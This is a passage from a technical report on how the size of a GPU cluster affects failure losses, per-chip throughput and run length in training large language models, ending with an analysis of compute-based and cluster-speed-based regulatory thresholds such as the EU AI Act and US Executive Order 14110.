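| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 51,000 |
| Meta's 2026 job | 32,000 | 83,000 |

The failure counts aren't strictly comparable because BLOOM's covers only broken chips, OPT's includes outside causes, and Lablup's includes some runs that operators ended themselves. Still, the per-chip rates differ about tenfold, with no clear trend by cluster size. Assuming equal recovery times, a 2,048-chip site with OPT's failure rate would lose as much time as a 12,000-chip site with Llama 3's.

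Over the 11 months, the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster alone ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. A driver bug caused one bad period, and a few servers with faulty network links caused another. That sevenfold range is nearly as large as the effect of shrinking a cluster to an eighth of its size, so good maintenance can matter about as much as having fewer chips.

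A few bad servers often cause much of the disruption. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 "lemon nodes" in the larger cluster, servers that kept failing but passed ordinary health checks. They made up 1.2% of the cluster and affected 13% of daily jobs. Across both clusters, finding and removing such servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips from 14% to 4%. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a training session.

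A site needs spare servers to replace faulty ones, and a small site needs proportionally more of them. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, calculated that on 99% of days two spare servers would be enough for a cluster of 2,048 chips and four would be enough for 16,384. Each server held 16 chips, so the spares add 1.6% to the smaller cluster and 0.4% to the larger one. Smaller projects have kept a larger share in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes the training of a 65-billion-parameter model, reports four spare servers alongside the 60 in use, and hardware trouble almost every week.

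### Fast recovery on 10,000 to 30,000 chips

Recovery takes longer on large clusters. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that stopping a job and rescheduling it from scratch took 454 seconds on 2,048 chips and 768 seconds on 16,384. The share of time lost therefore grows faster than the number of chips, unless the operator finds a faster way to restart.

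ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, avoids most of that delay. It keeps spare servers ready with their software loaded, and when engineers change the training code, the existing servers restart without going back through the scheduler. Each server also copies its part of the training state to another server's memory at every step, so the cluster repeats almost no work after a failure. This copying slows training by less than 1%.

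The system restarts a run without first identifying the broken part. If a run hangs, the system compares what the software on each server was doing and removes the whole group that looks abnormal. In a 9,600-chip job, this typically means removing eight servers when only one or two are faulty. Engineers can test the removed servers later, while training continues on the other chips.

With this system, a three-month run on 9,600 chips reached an effective training time of up to 97%. Wan and colleagues list 175 resolved incidents for that run, including deliberate restarts. If the run lost 3% of its time, the average incident took up about 22 minutes.

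The much smaller cluster in South Korea lost a similar share of its time, although it recovered much more slowly. Each abnormal stop took about an hour of repeated work and half an hour of reloading, or 2.7% of the 56 hours between stops. This excludes the wait before a restart, which could add hours when staff had to restart the run by hand. A cluster with few chips stops less often, which makes up for slow recovery and helps a developer that can't afford to build a system like ByteRobust.

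Ordinary synchronous training still worked well in Meta's 32,000-chip job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or one every 2.6 hours across the whole job, and an effective training time of 95% to 97%. This is better than the result for Llama 3, which was trained on half as many chips, partly because Meta had become quicker to isolate servers whose chips made errors.

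### What changes at 100,000 chips

Ordinary recovery works badly at about 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and in their tests recovery took up to ten minutes even after a lot of work to shorten it. A ten-minute recovery leaves eight minutes of training in every 18, an effective training time of 44%.

Much of the delay comes from reconnecting the chips. Starting all the network connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

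Meta's solution is to let the healthy part of the cluster keep training. In the test, engineers divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192. Each group held a complete copy of the model and trained on different data. Within a group, training was still fully synchronous, and the groups combined their adjustments to the parameters at the end of each step.

If a chip fails, only its group has to restart. The other 11 groups pause while the software removes the failed group from the exchange, then continue without it. Once the failed group has a replacement server, it copies the current parameters from a healthy group while the others compute their next step. At the end of that step, it contributes an adjustment of zero and receives the combined adjustment from the rest. All 12 groups can then continue with identical parameters.

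In each 18-minute cycle, the whole cluster stops for three minutes, runs with 11 of its 12 groups for seven and runs at full strength for eight:

**(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%**

The paper's formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives the 80% that it reports.

The 80% is also a little optimistic. When Meta's engineers shut down one group, training stopped for about three minutes, and it stopped for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. The 80% is based on a total of three minutes for both stops, which seems to assume two fixes that the engineers made or designed after the test. With the delays they measured, effective training time would be about 72%. They had only one chance to run the experiment at full size.

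Removing a group also reduces the data used in each step, which could affect the finished model. In tests with small models on 256 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found no noticeable difference in quality, even when they removed several groups at once for thousands of steps.

A small cluster would gain little from this method. Each group needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, and NVIDIA's scripts for Llama 3.1 405B require at least 576 chips. So a cluster of 2,048 could hold at most three groups, and each failure would idle a third of the chips. With failures 25 hours apart, restarting everything is simpler and wastes about 1% of the time.

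### How often would 100,000 chips fail?

The 18-minute figure doesn't match Meta's own log. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. At the log's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster that size would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes.

A failure every 18 minutes implies about 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, almost exactly the rate Kokolis and colleagues found on Meta's larger A100 cluster. Salpekar and colleagues may have used that older rate, although they don't say so. They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. Alternatively, a new cluster spread over several buildings may really fail more often per chip.

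Other estimates fall between the two. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from Llama 3 to a failure every 30 minutes on 96,000 chips. *MCCL* gives a similar figure for network faults alone, assuming each link lasts five years on average.

The choice makes a large difference. The table assumes ten minutes for ordinary recovery and Meta's three-minute stop for recovery by group.

| Time between failures | Ordinary recovery | Recovery by group |
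|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

If failures came every 50 minutes, ordinary recovery would already reach the 80% that Meta expects from its new method, so the 44% is best read as a pessimistic case. But even at the most favorable failure rate, a 100,000-chip cluster with ordinary recovery would lose a fifth of its time.

Failures are a bigger problem on larger clusters. Lee and colleagues project a failure every five minutes on 600,000 chips, where restarting everything might take over an hour, so ordinary training would make almost no progress. They propose giving groups of chips overlapping shares of the data, so that other groups can cover for one that fails. This requires two to three times as much computation per step.

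Faster recovery could close some of the gap between large and small clusters. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) calculate in *Leto* that recovering from each failure in 88 seconds would still take up 10.6% of the time on 131,072 chips, with a projected 0.23 hours between failures. On 2,048 chips with the same failure rate per chip, it would take up less than 0.2%. Their system keeps the training state in memory when a program crashes but the chip still works. In a simulation of 131,072 chips, it kept productive time above 95%. The real tests used at most 72 chips, and the system doesn't speed up recovery from failures that require a repair. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved only 23% of failures in 19 large jobs.

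### Problems that come with time

The number of some interruptions depends on how long a run lasts rather than how many chips it uses. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports eight system-wide outages in 855 days on Delta, a 1,168-GPU system at the University of Illinois. Network problems caused three, file system problems two and maintenance two. The remaining outage happened when a tornado made the power supply fluctuate.

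At that rate, a 54-day run has about an even chance of an outage, while a 432-day run would have four on average. The expected share of time lost is the same for both, just under 1% if each outage lasts a day. Using a smaller cluster for longer therefore neither increases nor reduces that share.

If each of Meta's 47 planned maintenance interruptions also stopped training for 15 minutes, together they took up 0.9% of the 54 days. A small cluster on the same maintenance schedule would also lose 0.9%. Adding this to the losses from unexpected failures gives a total of about 9% on 16,384 chips and 2% on 2,048. The 9% is consistent with Meta's statement that effective training time was above 90%.

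Ageing hardware is a more specific risk for long runs because it raises the failure rate. One chip in Lablup's log replaced a total of 254 faulty memory rows with spare ones over 55 days, mostly in a late surge, and later disappeared from the system. Wan and colleagues noticed more failures late in ByteDance's runs and attributed the increase partly to the strain of prolonged training, though new code for handling long texts also contributed.

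The small cluster's failure rate would have to be eight times as high throughout the 432-day run for it to lose 8% of its time, as the large cluster does. If the rate doubled halfway through, the number of failures would rise from 419 to about 630, and the time lost from 1% to 1.5%. None of these logs covers more than a few months of a single training run, so nobody has measured how quickly the rate rises over a year or more of continuous training.

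Engineers also interrupt runs themselves to change code or data. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 of these manual restarts across all of ByteDance's training jobs in a three-month period, or 17% of all incidents. These came from 778,135 jobs, most of them presumably small, so the total is a poor guide to any single run. Manual restarts accounted for 20 of the 175 incidents in the three-month run on 9,600 chips, and 31 of the 125 in a one-month run of a more complex model.

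At the first run's pace, a team would restart about 95 times in 432 days. Even at 454 seconds each, the restarts would take only about 12 hours, or 0.1% of the run. They can be well worth the time, since code improvements raised MFU by 25% in one of these runs and 58% in the other. But new code can introduce new faults, and ByteDance had to undo changes 12 times in the longer run and 14 times in the shorter one.

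On a shared computer, a training run may lose more time waiting for servers than it loses to the failures themselves. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a 40-billion-parameter model from Spain that its developers expected to train for about 215 days. Their cluster was new, which made faulty chips and maintenance stops more likely. Once it opened to other users, each new job also had to queue until enough servers were free. A long run that restarts hundreds of times needs its own chips, or at least priority over other users.

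### Errors that nobody notices

Hardware can also produce wrong results without any sign of failure, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. If it depends on chip-hours, as other hardware failures do, a run with the same total chip-hours as Llama 3's on 2,048 chips would also have about six detected cases, or one every 72 days, plus any that went unnoticed.

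In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn for giving wrong results. They paired each one with a healthy server, trained identical models on both and compared the results. Some of the withdrawn servers made errors constantly and others almost never. Within a single step, the errors changed the model's adjustments by at most about 5%. Over many steps, the loss stayed similar, but the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy server. When they fine-tuned existing models, the loss jumped on some faulty servers, and in some cases the errors ruined the model.

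*TrainSDC* (2026) explains that some errors fade as training continues, while others distort later adjustments and do lasting damage. An error that seems large at first is therefore not necessarily the most harmful.

Long runs give hidden defects more time to appear. Some of the servers Ma and colleagues examined had passed their tests when new and began to fail only after use in training. Heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests miss, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Cloud companies normally test servers between customers, so a server that works on one run for a year may go untested that whole year. The developer can pause the run for tests, and an hour of testing each month would take only 0.14% of the time on a cluster of any size.

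Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of the faulty machines. When other methods fail, ByteDance arranges its servers in a grid and repeats part of the training separately on each row, then on each column. The faulty server is the one where the failing row and column cross.

In Meta's 32,000-chip job, 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers came from seven servers, and investigations took several hours to several days. Stopping a cluster for two days to find the fault would waste about 1.5 million chip-hours with 32,000 chips and about 98,000 with 2,048. However, a fault may take longer to notice on a small cluster because it completes fewer steps a day.

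### What a cluster one eighth the size gains

With perfect reliability, a cluster with an eighth of the chips would take eight times as long. In practice it takes less than that, because it loses a smaller share of its time to failures. The table assumes that both clusters lose the same amount of time per failure, and that the smaller one always uses ordinary recovery.

| Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Effective time, larger | Effective time, smaller | Run length multiplied by |
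|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, failing every 18 minutes | 12,500 | 44% | 93% | 3.8 |
| The same, with recovery by group | 12,500 | 80% | 93% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 chips, failing every 50 minutes | 12,500 | 80% | 98% | 6.6 |
| 32,000 chips, as in Meta's 2026 job | 4,000 | 96% | 99.5% | 7.7 |
| 16,384 chips, as for Llama 3 | 2,048 | 92% | 99% | 7.4 |
| 2,048 chips | 256 | 99% | 99.9% | 7.9 |

In the first row, a run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take about a year on 12,500, rather than the two years that chip count alone would suggest. With recovery by group or a lower failure rate, it would take about 20 months. In the Llama 3 case, 54 days of work would take about 400 days on 2,048 chips instead of 432.

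Quicker restarts on small clusters would improve these figures slightly, but outages and maintenance would reduce the difference. Below about 30,000 chips, better reliability shortens the slower run by less than 10%, and a badly maintained small site could easily lose that advantage.

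## Throughput measurements: how cluster size affects the speed of each chip

Chips in a small cluster usually do slightly more useful arithmetic per second than chips in a large one, because they spend less of each step exchanging data. This gain adds to the time a small cluster saves on failures. In the best-documented test, the gain was about 7% for a cluster a quarter the size, but a shortage of memory can cancel it.

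### How developers split a model

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer consists of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe how developers divide this work among chips:

- **By data.** Groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different parts of the batch, the data for one training step. They combine their adjustments to the parameters once per step.
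- **By layer.** Each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the chip holding the next ones.
- **Within a layer.** Several chips share a single matrix multiplication and have to exchange results after every one or two. Developers usually keep this inside a server, where the links are fastest.

Mixture-of-experts models have a fourth option. Each token uses only a few of the model's many subnetworks, and different chips can hold different subnetworks.

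Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 chips, which held 64 copies of the model. Each copy was divided into eight groups of layers, and eight chips shared each group. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, had shown that such a combination could reach 52% of peak speed on 3,072 chips.

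If a developer doubles the number of chips by doubling the number of copies, but keeps the batch the same, each copy has half as much data to process, so the arithmetic takes half as long. Combining the adjustments takes as long as before, because the amount each chip sends depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of copies. If a step originally consisted of nine seconds of arithmetic and one of communication, communication would rise from 10% of the step to 18%. Developers can overlap some of the communication with the arithmetic by sending data while the chips are still calculating, but shorter arithmetic leaves less time for this.

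Splitting by layer also leaves chips idle. The last chips in the chain have nothing to do until the first results reach them, so developers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them through one after another. With p groups of layers and m pieces, the idle share is

**idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + i × m)**

Here i is the number of separate blocks of layers each group holds. A group can hold several because each piece can pass through the chain several times. Adding copies of the model leaves fewer pieces for each copy, which increases idle time.

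### Tests with a fixed model and a growing cluster

ByteDance ran the most detailed public test, though on chips from the generation before the H100. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on clusters of different sizes, with ByteDance's own software, also called MegaScale, and with Megatron-LM, the standard open-source alternative. The last column shows how many chip-days MegaScale would need to train on 300 billion tokens.

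| Chips | Sequences per step | MFU, MegaScale | MFU, Megatron-LM | Chip-days, MegaScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 65.3% | 53.0% | 18,100 |
| 1,024 | 768 | 59.0% | 44.7% | 20,100 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 59.1% | 48.7% | 20,100 |
| 6,144 | 6,144 | 57.3% | 47.8% | 20,700 |
| 8,192 | 6,144 | 54.9% | 43.3% | 21,600 |
| 12,288 | 6,144 | 55.2% | 41.2% | 21,500 |

Increasing the number of chips from 3,072 to 12,288 raised chip-days by 7% with MegaScale and 18% with Megatron-LM. The idle-time formula accounts for part of this increase. Each copy of the model occupied 64 chips, so the number of copies rose from 48 to 192, and each copy's share of the batch fell from 128 sequences to 32. If each piece was one sequence, the idle share rose from 0.9% to 3.5%.

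The amount of data per chip seems to affect each chip's speed more than the number of chips does. MFU was the same on 1,024 chips as on 3,072 chips with a batch eight times as large. MegaScale's speed per chip hardly changed when Jiang and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model and enlarged the batch in proportion to the cluster.

Software also made more difference than cluster size. On 12,288 chips, MegaScale's MFU was 14 percentage points higher than Megatron-LM's. Some of that lead came from changes to the model, which accounted for about a third of the improvement in a separate test on 256 chips. Even so, a small site with ordinary software could easily be slower per chip than a large site with a team of specialists.

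Llama 3.1 405B shows a similar effect on H100s. Meta reports an MFU of 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, with 16 million tokens per step in both cases, and attributes the drop to each copy of the model processing less data per step. The 38% at the bottom of Meta's range comes from a later stage of training on very long texts, so it isn't an effect of cluster size.

Results on newer chips are harder to compare. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report speeds on 16 to 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips, but the model, batch size and number format change along with the cluster size. The researchers warn that the figures aren't a controlled test of scaling.

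Distance makes communication slower in the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's network for 100,000 chips, a message between racks in the same zone of a building takes seven times as long as one within a rack. A message between zones takes 15 times as long, and one between buildings takes 30 times as long. The links between zones and between buildings also have less capacity than the chips could use at full load. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model in one building and sends only the combined adjustments to the model between buildings.

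A long run also risks a gradual loss of speed. In one of ByteDance's runs, MFU fell as training went on. Jiang and colleagues traced the decline to irregular delays in the software, such as automatic memory cleaning, which made the chips drift further out of step with one another. The decline stopped after they removed the code responsible. A developer would need to watch for such losses in a run of a year and a half.

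### Critical batch size

A developer can keep more chips busy by enlarging the batch, which is the data processed before each adjustment to the model. A larger batch makes each adjustment more accurate, so the model needs fewer steps. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the adjustment is already accurate enough that extra data adds little.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula from 2018 for the amount of data D that a model needs to reach a given loss with batch size B:

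**D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)**

D_min is the amount needed with very small batches. The number of steps is D divided by B, which gives

**steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B), where S_min = D_min/B_crit**

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. A larger batch can remove at most half of the remaining steps, however many chips the developer adds. Steps have to happen one after another, so

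**shortest possible run = S_min × shortest possible time per step**

Run length therefore has a minimum as well as a maximum. The minimum depends on B_crit, which researchers have measured mainly in small models.

Bergsma and colleagues found that B_crit grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the same relation in 2024, using a stricter threshold at which training needs 20% more data rather than twice as much. For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, Zhang's rule gives 28 to 36 million tokens per step, depending on the published version of the constant. By the formula above, B_crit would be five times that, or about 140 to 180 million. Both estimates extrapolate a long way from small experiments.

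In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters further at different batch sizes to find the critical size, above which the loss got worse. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

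In a smaller test, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The best loss differed by no more than 0.004 across these batch sizes. This suggests that the threshold from Zhang and colleagues' rule, about 1 million tokens for a run of this length, may be slightly too low.

How well large batches work also depends on the optimizer. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found that two newer optimizers stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW, the usual one, got worse. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token. Some training runs already use larger batches than Llama's. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes one that went from 8 million tokens per step to 32 million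 after the first 200 billion tokens.

However, the 2018 formula may not hold for all current training, because many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that under this schedule, small batches need less data than large ones at first but more later. They also found that below a certain batch size, a model never reaches the target loss. They tested models of at most 1 billion parameters.

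A small cluster can still use a large batch, because its chips can process the batch in pieces before updating the model's weights. At 16 million tokens per step, Llama's training takes about 975,000 steps. Each step takes about six seconds on 16,384 chips. On 2,048 chips, it would take about 48 seconds if each chip worked at the same speed, or about 43 seconds if each worked about a tenth faster in the smaller cluster.

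The small cluster could instead use a smaller batch. If B_crit is 140 to 180 million tokens, cutting the batch from 16 million tokens to 2 million would reduce the data needed by 7% to 9%. But each copy of the model would then process as little data per step as on the large cluster, and the gain in MFU would disappear. The developer can use the extra time per step to raise MFU or to reduce the data needed, but can't get the full benefit of both.

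A developer in a hurry may also choose a smaller model and train it on more text. Bergsma and colleagues found that this can reach the same loss sooner, because more text raises the critical batch size. It takes more computation than training at the most efficient ratio, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with more time can avoid the extra computation, although many train small models on a lot of text anyway because small models are cheaper to use.

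### The largest run that fits in three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled very large training runs, accounting for batch size, link speed and memory speed together. They simulated different ways of splitting an AI model across H100s to find the amount of training compute at which MFU falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For a three-month run, this happens at about 2×10^28 FLOP.

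A training run of that size would use 40 times the compute of Grok 4. With chips running at 40% of their peak speed, it would take more than six million H100s, or about six times the computing power of Colossus 2. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 5x a year from Grok 4, it will reach this level in late 2027.

Beyond that point, a developer can still finish larger runs in three months by accepting lower utilization, until delays make it impossible. Each matrix multiplication, with the communication around it, takes at least about nine microseconds, no matter how many chips share it. A step needs two multiplications per layer in each direction, so it can't be shorter than

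**time per step = 4 × number of layers × 9 microseconds**

For Llama's 126 layers, that comes to 4.5 milliseconds per step, so 975,000 steps would take 74 minutes. Nobody could build a cluster that trains the model that quickly, but the minimum time is longer for larger models, which have more layers and need more steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the absolute limit for a three-month training run at about 2×10^31 FLOP.

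Both limits grow with the square of the run length. A run that lasts twice as long can train a model with twice as many parameters on twice as much data, which takes four times the computation. The run does this by using twice as many chips for twice as long. It can use more chips because a larger model has more work to divide among them. The table applies this rule to the three-month figures.

| Run length | Largest efficient run (FLOP) | Absolute limit (FLOP) |
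|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2×10^28 | 2×10^31 |
| 6 months | 8×10^28 | 8×10^31 |
| 8.6 months | 1.6×10^29 | 1.6×10^32 |
| 12 months | 3.2×10^29 | 3.2×10^32 |

The same rule, used in reverse, gives a rough minimum length for an efficient run of a given size. This minimum is about four days for Llama 3.1 405B, on some 280,000 H100s, and about two weeks for a run as large as Grok 4's. The usual three months is well above the minimum, so developers at today's scale have plenty of room to make runs shorter or longer.

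These estimates are very sensitive to batch size, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume grows slowly, with the sixth root of compute. Epoch AI's later summary, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, raises the efficient limit from 2×10^28 to about 3×10^30 FLOP by using Zhang and colleagues' rule for batch size instead. Bergsma and colleagues' results support that correction, and Khona and colleagues' optimizers might allow still larger batches. The levelling-off that Merrill and colleagues saw is evidence against the correction, but their runs were thousands of times smaller than those considered here.

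Money would probably run out before training reached the corrected limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. They ignore chip failures and assume that work is spread perfectly evenly, so real clusters will lose speed earlier than their model predicts.

### When the small cluster is slower

Chips have to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. If a small cluster doesn't have enough memory, it can discard these results and calculate them again. An extra forward pass adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, which would cut useful speed by a quarter. Tao and colleagues measured a loss of about a fifth when they recomputed every layer, which reduced peak memory by about a quarter. The repeated arithmetic doesn't count towards MFU.

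Scarce memory can also force a developer to use small batches. Jiang and colleagues had to reduce their batch size from 6,144 sequences to 768 on clusters of 1,024 chips or fewer. Small batches leave more idle time between groups of layers. On 256 chips, increasing the batch size from 256 sequences to 768, with an optimizer suited to larger batches, raised MFU from 62.3% to 65.3%.

A cluster of 2,048 H100s is probably large enough to avoid both problems with Llama 3.1 405B. The optimizer's records take about six times as much memory as the weights, according to Wan and colleagues. The records, the weights and the adjustments to the weights together take roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes. The cluster has 164 terabytes of memory, so most of it is free for intermediate results if the developer spreads the load evenly. Memory becomes a more serious problem near the 576-chip minimum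 in NVIDIA's scripts.

Software can push that minimum much lower. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a system that trains models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single chip. The system keeps the parameters in the server's ordinary memory and sends them to the chip one layer at a time. Even with enough memory, though, one H100 running at 40% of peak would need about 3,000 years for Llama's training.

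### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems and training reinforces the successful ones. During pretraining, the chips can process every token of a text at once because the text already exists. When the model writes an answer, it has to produce each token before starting the next, so a long answer takes a long time no matter how many chips are used.

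If the longest answers have 50,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each round of answers takes more than eight minutes, and 2,000 rounds take 11.6 days. Using eight times as many chips won't shorten this if every round has to finish before the next begins. Developers can start new answers before the slowest ones finish, but the model then learns partly from answers written by an earlier version of itself.

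Large clusters also generate text less efficiently. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token, but it can use the same read for many answers at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for the H100 imply that about 300 simultaneous answers are needed to keep its arithmetic units busy. If each eight-chip server holds a copy of the model, a round of 4,096 answers is enough for only 14 servers, or about 110 chips. With more servers, each one works on fewer answers and spends more of its time reading weights. This estimate leaves out the memory needed to keep track of each answer, which can reduce how many answers a server can handle at once.

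Reinforcement learning therefore raises the minimum run length and gets more work from each chip in a small cluster. With an eighth of the chips, this stage should take less than eight times as long, especially if chips in the larger cluster were idle while a few long answers finished.

### Chip-hours at three sizes

The table multiplies MFU by effective training time to give the total saving for pretraining in the Llama example. Only the 41% MFU was measured. The other two are estimates that assume speed per chip changes by about 3.5% with each doubling of the cluster, as it did in ByteDance's test between 3,072 and 12,288 chips. For this to hold at 100,000 chips, the batch would probably have to be larger than Meta's. The effective training times are the estimates from the failure logs, and the one for the largest cluster assumes recovery by group.

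| H100s | MFU | Effective training time | Share of peak speed, overall | Chip-hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 45% | 99% | 45% | 24.0 million | 488 |
| 16,384 | 41% | 92% | 38% | 28.3 million | 72 |
| 100,000 | 38% | 80% | 30% | 35.1 million | 15 |

The small cluster needs 15% fewer chip-hours than the 16,384-chip cluster and about a third fewer than the 100,000-chip cluster. The 15% saving is worth about $12 million at the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per chip-hour. It also means that training on an eighth of the 16,384 chips takes 6.8 times as long, rather than eight times.

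If MFU stopped improving at the 43% Meta measured on 8,192 chips, the small cluster would need 25.1 million chip-hours, 11% fewer than the large one. If the small cluster had to recompute every layer and lost a fifth of its speed, it would need 30 million chip-hours, more than the large one, and the run would take 610 days.

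## Policy analyses: rules that count total compute and rules that count chips

Training Llama 3.1 405B takes about ten weeks on 16,384 H100s or sixteen months on 2,048, and uses 3.8×10^25 FLOP either way. Rules based on total compute treat the two runs alike, but rules based on cluster speed may not, because the slower run needs only an eighth of the chips.

### Lines on total compute

The European Union's AI Act counts total compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate their safety, including by having testers try to make them misbehave. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later,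 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, developers above the threshold must be open about their practices, report incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million.

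Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, and Grok 4 is above both. Neither result depends on how fast the developer trained the model. The word "cumulative" in the European text suggests that pausing and resuming a run doesn't reset the compute count.

A run on fewer chips reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold later. Llama's training reaches it about a quarter of the way through, on day 19 with the larger cluster and day 128 with the smaller one.

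Thresholds like these go out of date as they come to cover many models that are no longer unusual. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission can change the threshold but had not committed to doing so. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold also misses models as capable as those it first covered. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a 2026 model needs only about 4×10^23 FLOP to match one that took 10^25 in 2023.

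### Lines on a cluster's speed

A developer knows how much compute a run has used, but outsiders have to trust the developer's records or inspect them. Chips are easier to check, because an inspector can count them and they are in place before training begins. Some rules therefore also set a threshold for how fast a cluster can compute.

The US government used both kinds of threshold in Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on any cluster in a single data center with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. It didn't prohibit exceeding either threshold.

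To see how the two lines fit together, take the largest cluster that stays below the second and work out how long it needs to reach the first:

**time to reach the compute line = compute line / (cluster limit × utilization)**

Utilization here accounts for both chips running below peak speed and lost time. At 40% utilization, the US order's figures give 10^26 / (10^20 × 0.4), or 2.5 million seconds, which is 29 days. The table of chip-hours at three sizes has an estimate of 30% for 100,000 H100s, which would raise the time to 39 days.

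Developers of the largest models usually train for about three months, but a company with a cluster just below the reporting threshold for clusters could have trained a reportable model in a month or so. The cluster threshold was therefore too high to serve as a check on the model threshold, and the government would have depended on the company to report the model.

The order also didn't specify a number format for the cluster's speed, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and half as many in 8-bit. If the government counted in 16-bit and the developer trained in 8-bit at the same utilization, the 29 days would shrink to about two weeks.

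The Commerce Department proposed more detailed rules in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). They raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. They also excluded the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros, but they still didn't name a number format.

Under the proposal, companies would report each quarter on their plans for the next six months. The reports had to cover plans because a 29-day run can start and finish between two quarterly reporting dates, whereas an 8.6-month run would be in progress on at least two of them.

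In a separate section on foreign customers of US cloud companies, the order counted a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. This definition applied until the Commerce Department chose its own. The same model trained over two months on a cluster with half that capacity would not have counted. Requiring either condition instead of both avoids this, because a slow run still exceeds 10^26 operations.

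### How low the cluster limit has to be

A limit on cluster size supports a threshold on total training compute only if a cluster under the limit cannot reach the threshold in any run worth doing. Rule-makers can use the length of the longest useful run to set the limit. If a permitted cluster would take longer than that to reach the threshold, a developer who starts on it now will be overtaken by one who starts later.

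If a rule caps a developer's operations per second, newer chips don't let the developer train faster, so the relevant run length is the 10.9 months for algorithmic progress alone rather than the usual 8.6.

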